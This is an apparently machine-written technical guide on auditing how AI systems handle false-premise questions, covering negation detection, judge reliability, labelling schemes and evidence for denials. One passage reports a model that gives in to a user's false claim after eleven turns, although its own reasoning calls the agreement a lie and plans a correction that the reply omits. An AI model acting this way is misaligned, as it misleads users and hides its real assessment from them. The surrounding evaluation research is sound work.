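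Even if the claim reaches the judge intact, the judge can wrongly label it unsupported because the Harwick passage never mentions 1950. Judges sometimes make this kind of mistake with affirmative claims too. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a 27-billion-parameter judge answered "not enough information" for 59 of 105 claims whose reference label was "supported". One of the 59 claims named two men who were jailed after throwing bacon at a mosque, and the judge gave that answer because the passages did not include the men's names.

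*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) gave ten judges identical evidence, and each abstained on some claims that had a definite reference label. The abstentions were concentrated on certain claims, with at least seven judges abstaining on 26 of the 215 claims and none on 76. The paper notes that either weak evidence or overly strict judges could explain this. Neither study tested denials specifically. I expect denials to be harder to judge, since documents seldom record that something did not happen.

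Statements that information is missing cause similar trouble. RAGAS, a widely used tool, scores an answer by the share of its statements that the context supports. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) ran it on 20 responses to questions that the supplied material often covered only in part. All 20 scored below the maximum of 1, including five that Mohammadi had judged free of unsupported claims. RAGAS counted "I don't have that information" as unsupported, along with advice and arithmetic on the supplied figures. Mohammadi's own judge, which had a separate verdict for correctly withholding an answer, agreed with the hand labels on 19 responses, while RAGAS agreed on 15. The sample is tiny, and the same person wrote the rubric and the labels, but the cause of the RAGAS scores is clear enough.

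Judges also make the reverse error, reporting support for claims that the source does not address. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) tested seven recent models on claims about court decisions and found that they had more trouble recognising missing evidence than contradictions. One of the models, GLM-4.7, wrongly reported support for 1.18% of the claims that a decision contradicted and 9.55% of the claims that a decision did not address. A judge may therefore accept an unfounded denial as well as reject a sound one.

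More specific instructions may help. *MISHAP-Bench* (2026), a test of models that answer questions about audio, requires its annotators to distinguish hallucinating from correcting a premise. It also gives the judge a rubric for each question, of the form "Hallucinated if …". For the Harwick question, the rubric could be "Hallucinated if the answer states or assumes that the bridge was closed in 1950". Writing a rubric for each question suits a fixed test set better than live traffic, where nobody knows in advance which premises are false.

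### Cue words and their reach

This problem arose in medical records long before language models. Doctors' notes mention many conditions that the patient does not have, so a search for "infection" also finds "no sign of infection". *A Simple Algorithm for Identifying Negated Findings and Diseases in Discharge Summaries* (Chapman, Bridewell and colleagues, 2001) introduced NegEx, a set of rules for separating the two.

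NegEx works on one sentence at a time, after another program has marked the medical terms in it. It has a list of 35 phrases. Some are cues, such as "no", "without" and "denies". Others only look like negations, such as "not ruled out", and NegEx ignores them. If a cue comes before a medical term with at most five words in between, NegEx marks the term as absent. A few cues, such as "unlikely", apply to a term that comes before them.

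Three physicians labelled 1,235 mentions of medical conditions in 1,000 sentences to test NegEx. Its precision was 84.5% and its recall 77.8%. An older program, which had only six cues and applied each one to the rest of the sentence, had a precision of 68.4% and a recall of 88.3%. Limiting how far each cue applied prevented many false alarms but caused NegEx to miss conditions at the end of long lists.

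NegEx was right 92% of the time when it relied on the cue "no", but only 58% of the time with "not", which it used 24 times. Chapman and colleagues explain why with two examples. "This is not an infection" means there is no infection, but "This is not the source of the infection" implies that there is one. NegEx marks the infection as absent in both.

The same rule gives these results if we let it treat years as medical terms:

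| Sentence | Year | Words after "not" and before the year | Does the rule mark the year as denied? | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge was not closed in 1950. | 1950 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| The 1950 closure was not the county's fault. | 1950 | The year comes first | No | Yes |
| The county was not to blame for the 1950 closure. | 1950 | 4 | Yes | No |
| It was not closed in 1950 but in 1962. | 1962 | 5 | Yes | No |
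| The bridge was not, as far as the county's records show, closed in 1950. | 1950 | 9 | No | No |

The rule correctly handles the plain denial in the first row. The sentences in the second and third rows mean the same thing and both accept the false premise, but the rule gets only one of them right, and only because of the word order. In the fourth row, it treats the replacement fact as part of the denial. *ConText* (Chapman, Chu and Dowling, 2007) extended the method with termination terms, which mark where a cue stops applying. Treating "but" as a termination term would fix the fourth row. No list of words will fix the third, because the program would have to detect that "the 1950 closure" presupposes a closure.

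Finding the negation cue is the easier part. Kwon (2026), in *FACTWASH*, checked word lists against sentences that other researchers had annotated, mostly from scientific papers and news. The list of negation cues had a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.94 on documents that Kwon had not used to build it. After Kwon added three terms, no further candidates met the rule for inclusion, which suggests that the list was nearly complete. A list of phrases that attribute a statement to someone else found only 49% of the annotated attributions. Attributions matter here because "According to your question, the bridge was closed in 1950", like a denial, mentions the closure without asserting it, but contains no negation.

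An auditor can instead ask a language model for the scope, but its accuracy depends on the form of answer requested. Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, marked the negative word in each sentence and gave the model ten worked examples. Qwen3-4B, a small model from 2025, was right 76.0% of the time when it had to copy out the words in the scope, 32.6% when it had to give only the last word, and never when it had to label every word with a 0 or a 1. An auditor who wants to know what an answer denies should therefore have the model write out the denied statement in full.

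With either method, the program should label a flagged year "possibly denied" and keep the flag until someone has read the sentence. If it deletes the flag automatically, "The county was not to blame for the 1950 closure" will pass without review.

### How well models judge negated statements

Seo, Moon and Lim (2025), in *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models*, tested how a judge assesses statements containing "not". To build their dataset, NegHalu, they started with 6,257 examples from three existing test sets, each already labelled as hallucinated or sound. GPT-4o rewrote each statement by adding "not" once, so that the correct label flipped. For example, a true statement about the football club Bayern Munich became false, and a false one about the actor Michael Sheen became true. GPT-4o then checked every rewrite at three different settings, and Seo and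 colleagues kept only those that passed all three checks. They read the remaining 1,950 pairs themselves and corrected a few dozen.

On question answering, Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from 0.765 on the original statements to 0.553 on the negated ones. It fell from 0.783 to 0.450 on dialogue and from 0.660 to 0.518 on summaries. Half of the statements in each group were sound, so guessing would score 0.5.

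The models leaned heavily towards calling negated statements hallucinated. These are the combined results for the 1,200 negated statements from the three tasks:

| Model | Sound statements accepted, of 600 | Hallucinated statements rejected, of 600 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 78 | 504 |
| Llama-3-8B | 186 | 422 |
| Mistral-7B | 39 | 578 |
| Qwen3-4B | 37 | 467 |

Mistral accepted only 39 of the 600 sound statements. In an audit, a judge like this would flag nearly every correct denial. Better prompting helped little. With four worked examples and an instruction to reason step by step, Llama-3-8B averaged 0.511 across the three tasks, compared with 0.507 in the standard two-example set-up.

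Part of the effect may come from how Seo and colleagues made the statements. If someone asks which team won a match and the answer says that a particular team did not win, the answer can be true and still look wrong. Denying a false premise is a much more natural reply. The models they tested are also now old, and small at 4 to 8 billion parameters, because they lacked the computing resources to test larger ones.

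Newer models still make mistakes with negation. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (October 2026), Yoon, Lim and colleagues asked eight models pairs of questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" Any city other than Madrid would be a correct answer to the second. Among pairs where the model answered the ordinary question correctly, GPT-5.6 Luna repeated that answer to the negated question in 52.0% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 39.7%. The open models, whose confidence Yoon and colleagues could measure, repeated their original answer more often when they were more confident in it.

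These figures come from models answering questions, not grading answers, so they are not error rates for judges. "What is not the capital of Spain?" is also such an odd question that a model might take the "not" for a typing error. Still, a model that overlooks "not" in a short question could overlook it in a claim. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found very different accuracy on the same content depending on whether the negation was a prefix or the word "not". A judge that handles "unauthorised" well may therefore fail on "not authorised", or the reverse.

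### Leaving denials out of the check

Given these problems, some systems do not check denials. The grounding prompt in *RankJudge* skips negative and absence claims that the reference text does not contradict, as well as remarks such as "that earlier answer was wrong". Its stated reason for skipping the negative claims is that absence cannot be verified one claim at a time.

The rule makes sense for RankJudge's purpose. The system generates pairs of conversations in which one assistant reply contains a deliberate flaw, and it discards a pair if any other reply contains an ungrounded claim. Some of its simulated users are "misinformed" and confidently state false things that the assistant is supposed to correct. If the check flagged those corrections, the system would throw away good conversations.

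In an audit of a live system, the same rule would have these effects:

| Sentence in an answer | What the rule does | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge was not closed in 1950. | Leaves it out | Avoids a false alarm |
| The bridge was not closed to lorries from 1962. | Checks it, because the passage contradicts it | Catches the error |
| The bridge has never needed repairs. | Leaves it out | Misses an unsupported denial |
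| It is inaccurate to claim that the county helped to pay for the bridge. | Leaves it out as a remark about another claim | Misses a contradiction |

The last row is the most worrying. The passage says the county paid £150,000, so the answer has "corrected" a true statement. The prompt makes an exception for negative claims that contradict the passage, but not for remarks about other statements. A checker that followed the prompt literally would accept the false correction because of how it is phrased.

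*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) has a similar rule for absence statements. Under its annotation guidelines, a sentence such as "The search results did not find any indication of X" contains no verifiable claim. That is reasonable for fact-checking against the outside world, but a grounding auditor has the search results and can check them. If the Harwick system answers that its passages do not name the engineer, the words "Its engineer was Ada Lorne" in those passages prove the answer wrong.

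Leaving out denials also distorts the score. An answer that contains only a denial then yields no claims to check, so the share of supported claims is zero divided by zero. A program that passes every answer with no unsupported claims will pass this one even if the denial is wrong. It is safer to extract the denial with its "not" intact, label it as a denial and check it separately.

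## Labelling answers to questions with a false premise

Once an auditor knows that a question has a false premise, each answer needs a label for how it handles that premise. These seven answers to "Why was the Harwick Bridge closed in 1950?" cover the usual cases:

| Label | Answer |
|---|---|
| Accepts | "It was closed in 1950 for repairs to its deck." |
| Denies | "The bridge was not closed in 1950." |
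| Absence | "The sources do not record a closure in 1950." |
| Silent correction | "The bridge was closed to lorries from 1962." |
| No stance | "I can't help with that question." |
| Contradicts itself | "The bridge was not closed in 1950. The closure lasted six weeks." |
| Denies, wrong replacement | "The bridge was not closed in 1950. It was closed to lorries from 1926." |

The answer that accepts the premise clearly fails. The self-contradictory answer is hardly better, because its second sentence describes a closure that never happened. The silent correction gives a true fact but leaves the user to work out that the question was mistaken. The refusal is unhelpful, though not misleading.

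An answer can correct the user and still be useful. *FPCO-Dialog* (Ma, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions that misdescribe a photograph. When asked whether a "cat" had its mouth slightly open, Qwen3.6-Plus replied that the animal was a dog, and then answered yes. This is a denial and not a self-contradiction, because the "yes" is about the dog in the photograph. The Harwick answer that goes on to give the length of the closure is different, because there was no closure.

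### Deciding on a label

Before reading any answers, the auditor writes the premise as a full sentence ("The Harwick Bridge was closed in 1950") and notes what the corpus has in its place (a closure to lorries from 1962). The auditor then works through these questions in order:

1. Does the answer assert the premise in its own voice? It does if it states the premise as true, or says something that could be true only if the premise were. If it doesn't, skip to question 3.
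2. Does the answer also deny the premise? If so, label it "contradicts itself". If not, label it "accepts". Stop here in either case.
3. Does it say that the premise is false? If so, label it "denies", or "denies, wrong replacement" if it goes on to offer a wrong fact.
4. Does it say that the sources do not mention or confirm the premise? Label it "absence".
5. Does it give the correct fact without commenting on the premise? Label it "silent correction".
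6. Label anything else "no stance".

The auditor first asks what the answer says in its own voice. An auditor who looked for denials first might see the "not" in "The 1950 closure was not the county's fault" and label the answer a denial, even though it accepts the premise that there was a closure in 1950.

Some answers need more care:

| Answer | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "The county's report on the 1950 closure gives no reason for it." | Accepts | It treats the closure as real. |
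| "The bridge was probably closed in 1950 for repairs." | Accepts | The user still comes away believing in a closure. |
| "If the bridge was closed in 1950, repairs are the likeliest reason." | No stance | It leaves open whether there was a closure. |
| "A closure in 1950 sounds plausible, but the bridge stayed open." | Denies | It ends by rejecting the premise. |
| "The sources record no closure in 1950, so the bridge was open." | Denies | It draws a conclusion about the bridge, not just the sources. |

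Two of these decisions follow the judge's instructions in *MISHAP-Bench*, which are to read the whole reply and decide what its final position is. The judge ignores any statement the reply withdraws, but a hedge such as "probably" does not count as a withdrawal.

The same instructions require the judge to mark an answer as hallucinated if it treats an invented source as real. For example, one question in the benchmark cites a "Mridangam Rhythm Atlas", which does not exist. A reply that the atlas doesn't cover the point must be marked as hallucinated, even though it reads like a careful absence statement, because it implies that the atlas exists. The answer about the county's report has the same problem if that report doesn't exist.

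### How four studies draw the lines

CREPE, from 2022, is a set of general questions with false presuppositions, and FreshQA, from 2023, includes false-premise questions in a test of up-to-date knowledge. More recent studies include detailed rules for grading answers to such questions, but the rules differ between studies.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Correcting*, sorted responses to 300 false premises into four classes:

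- **Strong correction:** the response says that the premise is false, points the user to the right information, says that it can't verify the claim, or refuses outright.
- **Weak correction:** it fixes or leaves out the false detail without comment.
- **Weak compliance:** it builds on the premise but includes a hedge, a disclaimer or hypothetical wording.
- **Strong compliance:** it treats the premise as established fact.

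In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) took 100 questions from CREPE and had a simulated user argue for each false premise for up to 25 turns. They count a reply as a collapse only if the model asserts the premise in its own voice and without conditions. Their judge separately records whether the correct position still appears, because a model can stop defending that position without asserting the false premise.

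In one conversation, the user insists that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors in the road. DeepSeek V4 Pro explains that the sensors detect metal and maintains this for eleven turns, then agrees with the user. Its reasoning trace describes agreeing as a lie and includes a plan to add a corrective note, but the reply omits the note. An auditor should label only the reply, since that is all the user normally sees.

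Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, had a judge compare each response with the claim in the question and choose "agree", "disagree" or "neutral". In *MISHAP-Bench*, the main verdict is "grounded" or "hallucinated". For its questions about world knowledge, a response that only fails to correct a false claim counts as grounded, but one that states the claim as true, or gives an answer that makes sense only if the claim is true, counts as hallucinated.

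None of these studies used the Harwick question, but their published definitions give roughly these results:

| Harwick answer | Chen and colleagues | Tang and colleagues | *MISHAP-Bench* | Sathyanathan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts | Strong compliance | Collapse | Hallucinated | Agree |
| Denies | Strong correction | No collapse | Grounded | Disagree |
| Absence | Strong correction | No collapse | Grounded | Neutral or disagree |
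| Silent correction | Weak correction | No collapse | Grounded | Neutral |
| No stance | Strong correction | No collapse | Grounded | Neutral |
| Contradicts itself | Unclear | Probably collapse | Hallucinated | Neutral |
| Denies, wrong replacement | Strong correction | No collapse | Grounded | Disagree |

The studies label plain acceptance and plain denial the same way, but refusals are harder to compare because each study treats them differently. Chen and colleagues put refusals in the same class as explicit corrections, so a model that refused every request would have a perfect correction rate. Tang and colleagues count a conversation as collapsed from the start if the model's first reply does not state the correct position, so a refusal that doesn't state it counts as a collapse in the first reply but not in a later one.

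The "neutral" label has a different weakness. Sathyanathan and colleagues apply it both to responses that neither agree nor disagree with the claim and to responses that do both, so their results don't separate harmless refusals from self-contradictory answers.

Whether a study counts hedged acceptance of a false premise as a failure can change its headline figure several times over. When Chen and colleagues added only a formatting request to each false premise, Gemini 3 Flash accepted 5.5% of the premises outright and another 20.0% with a hedge. Its failure rate is 25.5% if hedged answers count as failures and 5.5% if they don't.

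Silent corrections are hard to label even with a written rule. Ma and colleagues count a response as a correction if it replaces the wrong description with the right one. In one of their examples, the question added a false detail to a photograph of a pizza, placing it "on a black tray near an oven". Qwen3.6-Plus described the crust of the pizza "on the black tray" and left out the oven. Ma and colleagues present this as a failure to correct, but Chen and colleagues' definition of weak correction includes leaving out the false detail. If an auditor gives these answers a separate label, "silent correction", they can be counted either way later without rereading.

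### A wrong fact after a correct denial

All four studies would pass the answer that denies the 1950 closure and then dates the lorry ban to 1926. *MISHAP-Bench* deliberately requires the judge to call a response grounded when it rejects the question's false claim but replaces it with a wrong fact.

The rule makes sense because the question tests whether a model accepts a false claim, and this model did not. Getting the year of the lorry ban wrong is a different error, probably with a different cause, such as a misread passage. Combining the two errors in one label would also penalize helpfulness. A system that only says "The bridge was not closed in 1950" would score better than one that adds the year and usually gets it right. The rule also saves the judge from researching every extra fact in a correction.

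But the user who reads the answer has swapped one false belief for another, and may trust the new one more because it came as a correction. The rule also fits poorly with the benchmark's definition of hallucination, which is presenting information as fact without support from the relevant evidence. The 1926 date meets that definition, and the judge would have had to mark it as hallucinated if the user had only asked when the lorry ban began. As worded, the rule even keeps a wrong fact from being marked as hallucinated when the response ignores the false claim instead of rejecting it.

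The objections are decisive for a grounding audit, because its purpose is to check dates, numbers and names, and a replacement fact usually contains at least one of these. But failing the whole answer would hide that the system handled the premise correctly.

The solution is to record two labels, one for the answer's stance on the premise and one for the grounding of everything else it says. Either can go wrong without the other:

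| | Rest of the answer is grounded | Rest of the answer is not grounded |
|---|---|---|
| **Denies the premise** | "The bridge was not closed in 1950. It was closed to lorries from 1962." | "The bridge was not closed in 1950. It was closed to lorries from 1926." |
| **Accepts the premise** | "The bridge, which opened on 3 May 1931, was closed in 1950." | "The bridge was closed in 1950 for repairs to its deck." |

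"Denies, wrong replacement" then no longer needs its own label, which leaves six stances. If an answer contains only its stance, the auditor records "nothing else to check" instead of counting it as grounded, because otherwise a system could raise its grounding score by saying less. A denial also needs its own evidence, which the auditor checks separately.

*MISHAP-Bench* shows that a single label can hide large differences between models. On questions about world knowledge, Qwen2.5-Omni hallucinated in 23.9% of its responses and Gemini 3.7 Flash in 24.4%. On questions that contained a false claim, the rates were 54.6% for Qwen and 25.8% for Gemini. Gemini did much worse on questions that nobody could answer from the clip, such as who had recorded it, with a rate of 34.2% against Qwen's 1.4%. The benchmark also records each response's stance, and by that measure Qwen declined to answer about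 three quarters of the knowledge questions about speech and everyday sounds.

### How well judges agree with people

The studies had people label some of the same responses as their AI judges:

| Study | What the judge received | Sample | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sathyanathan and colleagues | The claim, but not whether it was true | 397 | F1 of 0.93 |
| Chen and colleagues | A description of the error | 200 | Kappa of 0.87 for two classes, 0.81 for four |
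| Ma and colleagues | The question with and without the error | 360 | Kappa of 0.83 to 0.86 |
| *MISHAP-Bench* | A rubric for each question | 1,000 | Kappa of 0.80 |
| Tang and colleagues | The premise and the correction | 50 | Kappa of 0.72 |

The judges agreed with a person about as well as the two human annotators in Ma and colleagues' study agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.86).

Some of the figures deserve less weight than others. *MISHAP-Bench* used disagreements on its annotated responses to improve its rubrics and prompt, and took its worked examples from the same responses. It then measured agreement on those responses, so agreement on new ones could be lower. Tang and colleagues had one person label 50 turns from the false-premise conversations, and that person disagreed with the judge on seven. Their judge's task was also harder, because a model under sustained pressure often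 concedes a little at a time.

Judges are least reliable in the middle of the scale. Sathyanathan and colleagues' judge had an F1 of 0.95 on "agree" and 0.93 on "disagree", but only 0.80 on "neutral". The labels from Chen and colleagues' judge differed from human labels on 28 of the 200 responses, and about 19 of those differences were between weak correction and weak compliance. An auditor who can have people review only a few answers should choose silent corrections and hedged answers.

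A second judge is a poor substitute for that review. Ma and colleagues used GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as judges, which agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.96 on the responses that people had also labelled. That is well above either judge's agreement with the people, so the two models seem to share many mistakes, which comparing them would not reveal.

### Why the judge needs the premise

These judges did far better than the ones Seo and colleagues tested on bare negated statements. Those models were older and smaller, but the tasks also differ. A judge given only "The bridge was not closed in 1950" has to work out whether the statement is true and handle the "not" correctly. If it is also given the premise, "The bridge was closed in 1950", and told that this premise is false, it only has to decide whether the answer rejects it. Chen and colleagues make this point about their own judge,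 which checks whether a response deals with a known error and doesn't have to detect the error itself.

The judge may not need to be told that the premise is false. Sathyanathan and colleagues gave their judge the claim without saying whether it was true, and instructed it to ignore outside knowledge. Its labels still closely matched people's, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from telling the judge which statement to look for. No study in the table ran the same judge with and without the premise. The closest test is in *MISHAP-Bench*, which added components to its judge one at a time. Adding a rubric for each question improved agreement with people more than adding worked examples, web search or a better prompt did.

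In a live system, nobody supplies the premise, so the auditor has to list each question's assumptions, check them against the corpus, and pass the relevant one to the judge. A language model can draft the list, but asking it to spot false premises unaided is risky.

In *IRB*, Do, Taleka and colleagues (2026) generated 1,000 questions from Wikipedia articles, and gave 200 of them a false premise by changing a detail such as a name, date or country. One example is a question about which geological formation in Peru contains fossils of a certain species, although the formation is not in Peru. The prompt encouraged models to reply "False premise question" where appropriate.

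Without any documents, DeepSeek-R1 identified 39.5% of the false premises and Llama 4 Scout 31%, the highest rates among the eight models. GPT-5 identified 24%. But Do and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout tended to label any question as having a false premise, even when the premise was true. With retrieved documents, DeepSeek-R1's rate fell to 22.8% and Llama 4 Scout's to 20.5%, while GPT-5's rose to 50.5%.

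A program that always printed "False premise question" would identify all 200 false premises and score 20% on the whole test. According to the published figures, six of the eight models scored lower than that without documents.

The models in this experiment answered questions rather than graded answers, but a judge that has to find the false premise itself faces much the same task and could easily have the same bias. A judge might also err in the opposite direction and miss nearly all the false premises, since GPT-4.1 identified only 2.8% of them even with documents.

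### Adding questions with true premises

If every question in a test has a false premise, a system can score well by always contradicting the user. To detect this, the auditor has to include questions with true premises, such as "In what year did the lorry ban on the Harwick Bridge begin?" The auditor still labels an answer that there was no lorry ban "denies", but counts it as an error. The auditor should report how often the system denies false premises and how often it denies true ones.

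Sathyanathan and colleagues included true claims throughout, and their results would be easy to misread otherwise. They put each of about 13,000 claims to the models in five ways, from a neutral question, such as whether the Great Sphinx lies east of the Nile, to a demand for a report confirming the claim. Here is how often two models gave the right response:

| Model and condition | False claims | True claims |
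|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B without reasoning, neutral question | 72.7% | 46.8% |
| GPT-OSS 20B without reasoning, demand for a report | 15.5% | 75.7% |
| Qwen 3 8B without reasoning, all five wordings | 54.7% | 76.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B with reasoning, all five wordings | 67.2% | 69.8% |

When the user became insistent, GPT-OSS agreed more often with both true and false claims. Its results on the false claims alone would suggest a loss of knowledge. With reasoning, Qwen's accuracy rose by 12.5 percentage points on false claims but fell by seven points on true ones, so at least part of the improvement came from agreeing less often, whether or not the claim was true.

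Ma and colleagues also used accurate questions as controls. In each conversation, the first three questions described the photograph correctly and the next seven repeated one false description. The models wrongly "corrected" only about 1% of the accurate questions. This is reassuring, but the judges received a note saying which questions were accurate, which may have made them less likely to report a correction there. The accurate questions also always came first, so the figure doesn't show whether a model wrongly corrects more of them after a user has made a mistake.

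An auditor can prevent both problems by mixing true and false premises in random order and giving the judge each premise as a statement, without saying whether it is true. The judge reports only whether the answer accepts, denies or avoids the statement, and a program then looks up whether that was the right response. Silent corrections need a separate check, because the judge can't recognise one without knowing the correct fact.

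The wording of a test question can also affect whether a model corrects a false premise. Chen and colleagues gave the models each premise by itself and then inside an ordinary writing task, with instructions such as a word limit or a request for no extra commentary. When asked to describe the features of Tesla's Model S at its launch in 2008, DeepSeek-V3.2 corrected the launch date to 2012. When the same request was part of a literature review, it described a 2008 launch as fact.

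GPT-5.1 corrected 289 of the 300 premises when they stood alone, but accepted 259 of those 289 in at least one of up to ten task versions, which is a worst-case figure. In a separate experiment that added the task instructions to all 300 premises, GPT-5.1 accepted 30.0% of them outright, compared with 0.7% when they stood alone. An audit that uses only short, direct questions will therefore make a system look more reliable than it is for people who use it to draft documents. Auditors should take the wording of test questions from real requests, including any instructions about length and format.

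Each premise also needs a date, because a false premise can later become true. Chen and colleagues' examples include a request to compare Gemini 4.5 with GPT-6.5, neither of which existed when they wrote it. If companies release models with those names, an answer that denies they exist will become wrong. In a grounding audit, the auditor should record which version of the corpus they used to check each premise, and recheck the premises whenever the corpus changes.

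## Checking whether a denial is itself supported

An answer can reject a false premise without evidence against it. In an example from Leung and colleagues, a user asked how much a company called Green Fields had raised through large-scale financing in December 2018. The system replied that the company "did not raise any funds" that month. The retrieved passages covered 2018 but did not mention fundraising, and nothing in the corpus showed that the company had raised no money. The system should have replied that the documents did not contain the answer.

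Many systems answer questions even when evidence is missing. In *GaRAGe* (Sorodoc, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), a test with 2,366 questions, the best model declined to answer in only 31% of the cases where it had no relevant passage.

### Contradiction, silence and complete records

A denial needs more evidence than an absence statement. Which of the two an answer can use depends on what the corpus contains:

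| What the corpus contains | Example | Wording it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Text that contradicts the premise | "The bridge stayed open to all traffic until 1962." | "The bridge was not closed in 1950." |
| Nothing on the matter | "It was closed to lorries from 1962." | "The sources do not record a closure in 1950." |
| Nothing on the matter, in a source that would list it | A register of every closure of a county bridge from 1930 to 1970, with no entry for Harwick in 1950 | "The bridge was not closed in 1950, according to the county's register." |

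The absence statement is also accurate in the first and third rows, but it tells the user less than the corpus does.

The second row quotes the actual Harwick passage. A lorry ban that began in 1962 is compatible with a closure in 1950, so the passage neither supports nor contradicts the premise.

The judge's prompt in *LLMpedia* (2026) allows the verdict "refuted" only if the evidence contains a statement incompatible with the claim, and requires "insufficient" if the evidence doesn't mention the matter. Without this rule, according to the paper, a naive judge treats missing evidence as evidence against the claim. The rule is a good default, but it has no exception for complete records, so a judge that followed it would reject a denial based on the county's register.

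### When silence means "no"

If a railway timetable lists no train at 3 a.m., a traveller can conclude that there isn't one. This reasoning relies on the closed-world assumption, which treats anything missing from a source as false. Under the open-world assumption, anything missing is unknown. Applying the closed-world assumption to the whole Harwick passage would lead to the absurd conclusion that nobody ever walked across the bridge, because the passage mentions no pedestrians.

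*ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) also describes a local closed-world assumption, which treats missing facts as false only on topics for which someone has declared the source complete. An auditor could apply it to the closures in the county's register, but not to the reasons for closure if the register gives them only occasionally.

The source also has to be complete for the question at hand. Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026), in *When Absence Is Evidence*, write S(q) for the scope of the question and S(E) for the scope of the evidence. Silence supports a "no" only if the evidence covers all of S(E) and

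S(q) ⊆ S(E),

which means that everything the question asks about lies within the scope of the evidence. A complete register for 1955 to 1970 fails this test for a question about 1950. So does a register that leaves out closures shorter than a week, because the user's question covers short closures too.

Min and colleagues tested whether models apply this condition. In one of their examples, the question is whether any paper at a conference has a certain phrase in its title, and none of the listed titles contains it. The answer is "no" if the list is the official index for the whole conference. It is "unknown" if the list contains only the top 20 search results, or only the papers from the main track.

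Without an explicit rule, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered "no" in 40.8% of the cases where the right answer was "unknown", and Gemma-4-12B did so in 76.0%. The opposite error, answering "unknown" when the right answer was "no", was much rarer, at 11.8% for Haiku and 0.9% for Gemma. Stating the rule helped Haiku when the list was also explicitly labelled as complete or partial. Haiku then answered both versions correctly in 97.8% of pairs. When it had to infer completeness from the kind of source, it answered both correctly in only 10.6%.

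Belardinelli and colleagues removed this difficulty by telling the models exactly which kinds of fact were complete, and several models were then too cautious. DeepSeek V4 Pro always answered "unknown" when it should have, but when it had been told the relevant facts were complete, it correctly treated a missing fact as "false" only 62% of the time. Llama 4 Maverick got over 99% of those cases right.

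The two studies used different models and tasks, but both suggest that an auditor should not leave the decision to a judge. Before the audit, the auditor should list which sources are complete, what each one covers and up to what date. The list should also say why each source is believed to be complete, such as a statement in the document or confirmation from the corpus owner. A program can then apply the rule. Someone also has to check that the parsed copy has every page, because if the parser lost the page for 1950, the register would appear to show no closure.

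### Why the retrieved context is not enough

An auditor can confirm "The passages I was given do not mention a closure" by reading the retrieved passages, but needs to search the whole corpus to confirm "The sources do not record a closure", because that claim covers every source.

Leung and colleagues give an example in which the difference between the context and the corpus changed the answer. A user asked which of two defendants, H. Price or G. Torres, had received the longer sentence. The system answered Torres, with four years, and added that the context did not mention Price's sentence. That was true, but a passage in the corpus recorded that Price had received eight years. The retriever had found this passage, but a second model that reorders the search results had ranked it too low to reach the answering model.

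In *Re:CAP*, Joshi, Bhathena and colleagues (2026) developed a method to look for relevant material that retrieval has missed. Re:CAP lists the topics that an answer and its retrieved passages cover, then has a model write questions about topics that seem to be missing. It puts these questions to the same retriever, and a judge decides whether each new document adds anything. The process repeats until it finds no new topics or reaches a limit. They tested the method on public test sets and on two live systems at JPMorgan Chase, the bank where they work.

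One test of whether retrieving more results would have been enough compared the relevant documents that Re:CAP found with the top 500 results from each of three ordinary searches (keyword, embedding and a combination of the two). On TREC-COVID, a biomedical collection, 21.2% of those relevant documents were in none of the three sets of results. Three people read 123 documents that the searches had missed, most of them from TREC-COVID, and judged by majority vote that 78.9% added relevant information to the original answer.

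Questions in TREC-COVID have about 493 relevant documents each, which makes misses much more likely. On HotpotQA, where each question has two relevant documents, all three searches missed only 2.5% of what Re:CAP found. A question about one closure of one bridge is more like those in HotpotQA. But ordinary systems pass far fewer than 500 results to the model, so an absence statement based on their context is less reliable than these figures suggest.

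Re:CAP can show that retrieval missed something, but it can't prove that retrieval found everything. On TREC-COVID it found only 22% of the relevant documents. It also counts topics instead of individual facts. If the system had already retrieved the lorry ban, Re:CAP might treat a document about a closure in 1950 as part of the same topic and report no gap. Joshi and colleagues recommend a finer-grained check for fact verification. They also point out that probing cannot find what the corpus lacks, so the auditor still has to check separately whether the corpus is complete.

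### Searching for both sides

The auditor starts by restating the premise as a positive claim, such as "The Harwick Bridge was closed in 1950." *Don't Let It Hallucinate* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2025) automates a similar step by having a model reduce each question to a relation and the things it connects, so a question about whether a film received an Oscar nomination becomes Nominated(film, award). Two people graded 200 of these conversions and found that all matched the question. The system then calls a premise false only if the retrieved evidence conflicts with it, and otherwise treats the question as valid. These two outcomes are too coarse for an audit, which also has to record when the corpus has no evidence either way.

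A denial is wrong if the corpus supports the premise, and supported if the corpus contradicts it. If the corpus doesn't address the premise, the denial is unsupported unless a complete source covers the question.

A single search for the premise is likely to be one-sided, because the question's wording steers the search towards text that shares its assumption. *FVA-RAG* (Ravishankara, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks about the health benefits of eating glass. A retriever that looks for similar text will favour passages about health benefits, eating and glass, including satire and myths that other pages debunk.

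Ravishankara argues for this bias but doesn't measure it. Banerjee and Usbeck (2026) provide better evidence in *MOLDCAST*. They took pairs of nearly identical Wikipedia sentences that disagreed about a fact and used a paraphrase of one as the query. An ordinary similarity search ranked the contradicting sentence above the agreeing one for only 1.2% of queries. The test makes this result likely, because the query rewords the agreeing sentence, but a user who repeats a myth found in the corpus creates much the same situation. The contradicting sentence is also very similar to the query, so it may be only a few places lower in the results, and an auditor should read well past the first result.

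For the Harwick question, the auditor would run at least these searches:

| Aim | Search terms |
|---|---|
| Find the premise | "Harwick Bridge closed 1950" |
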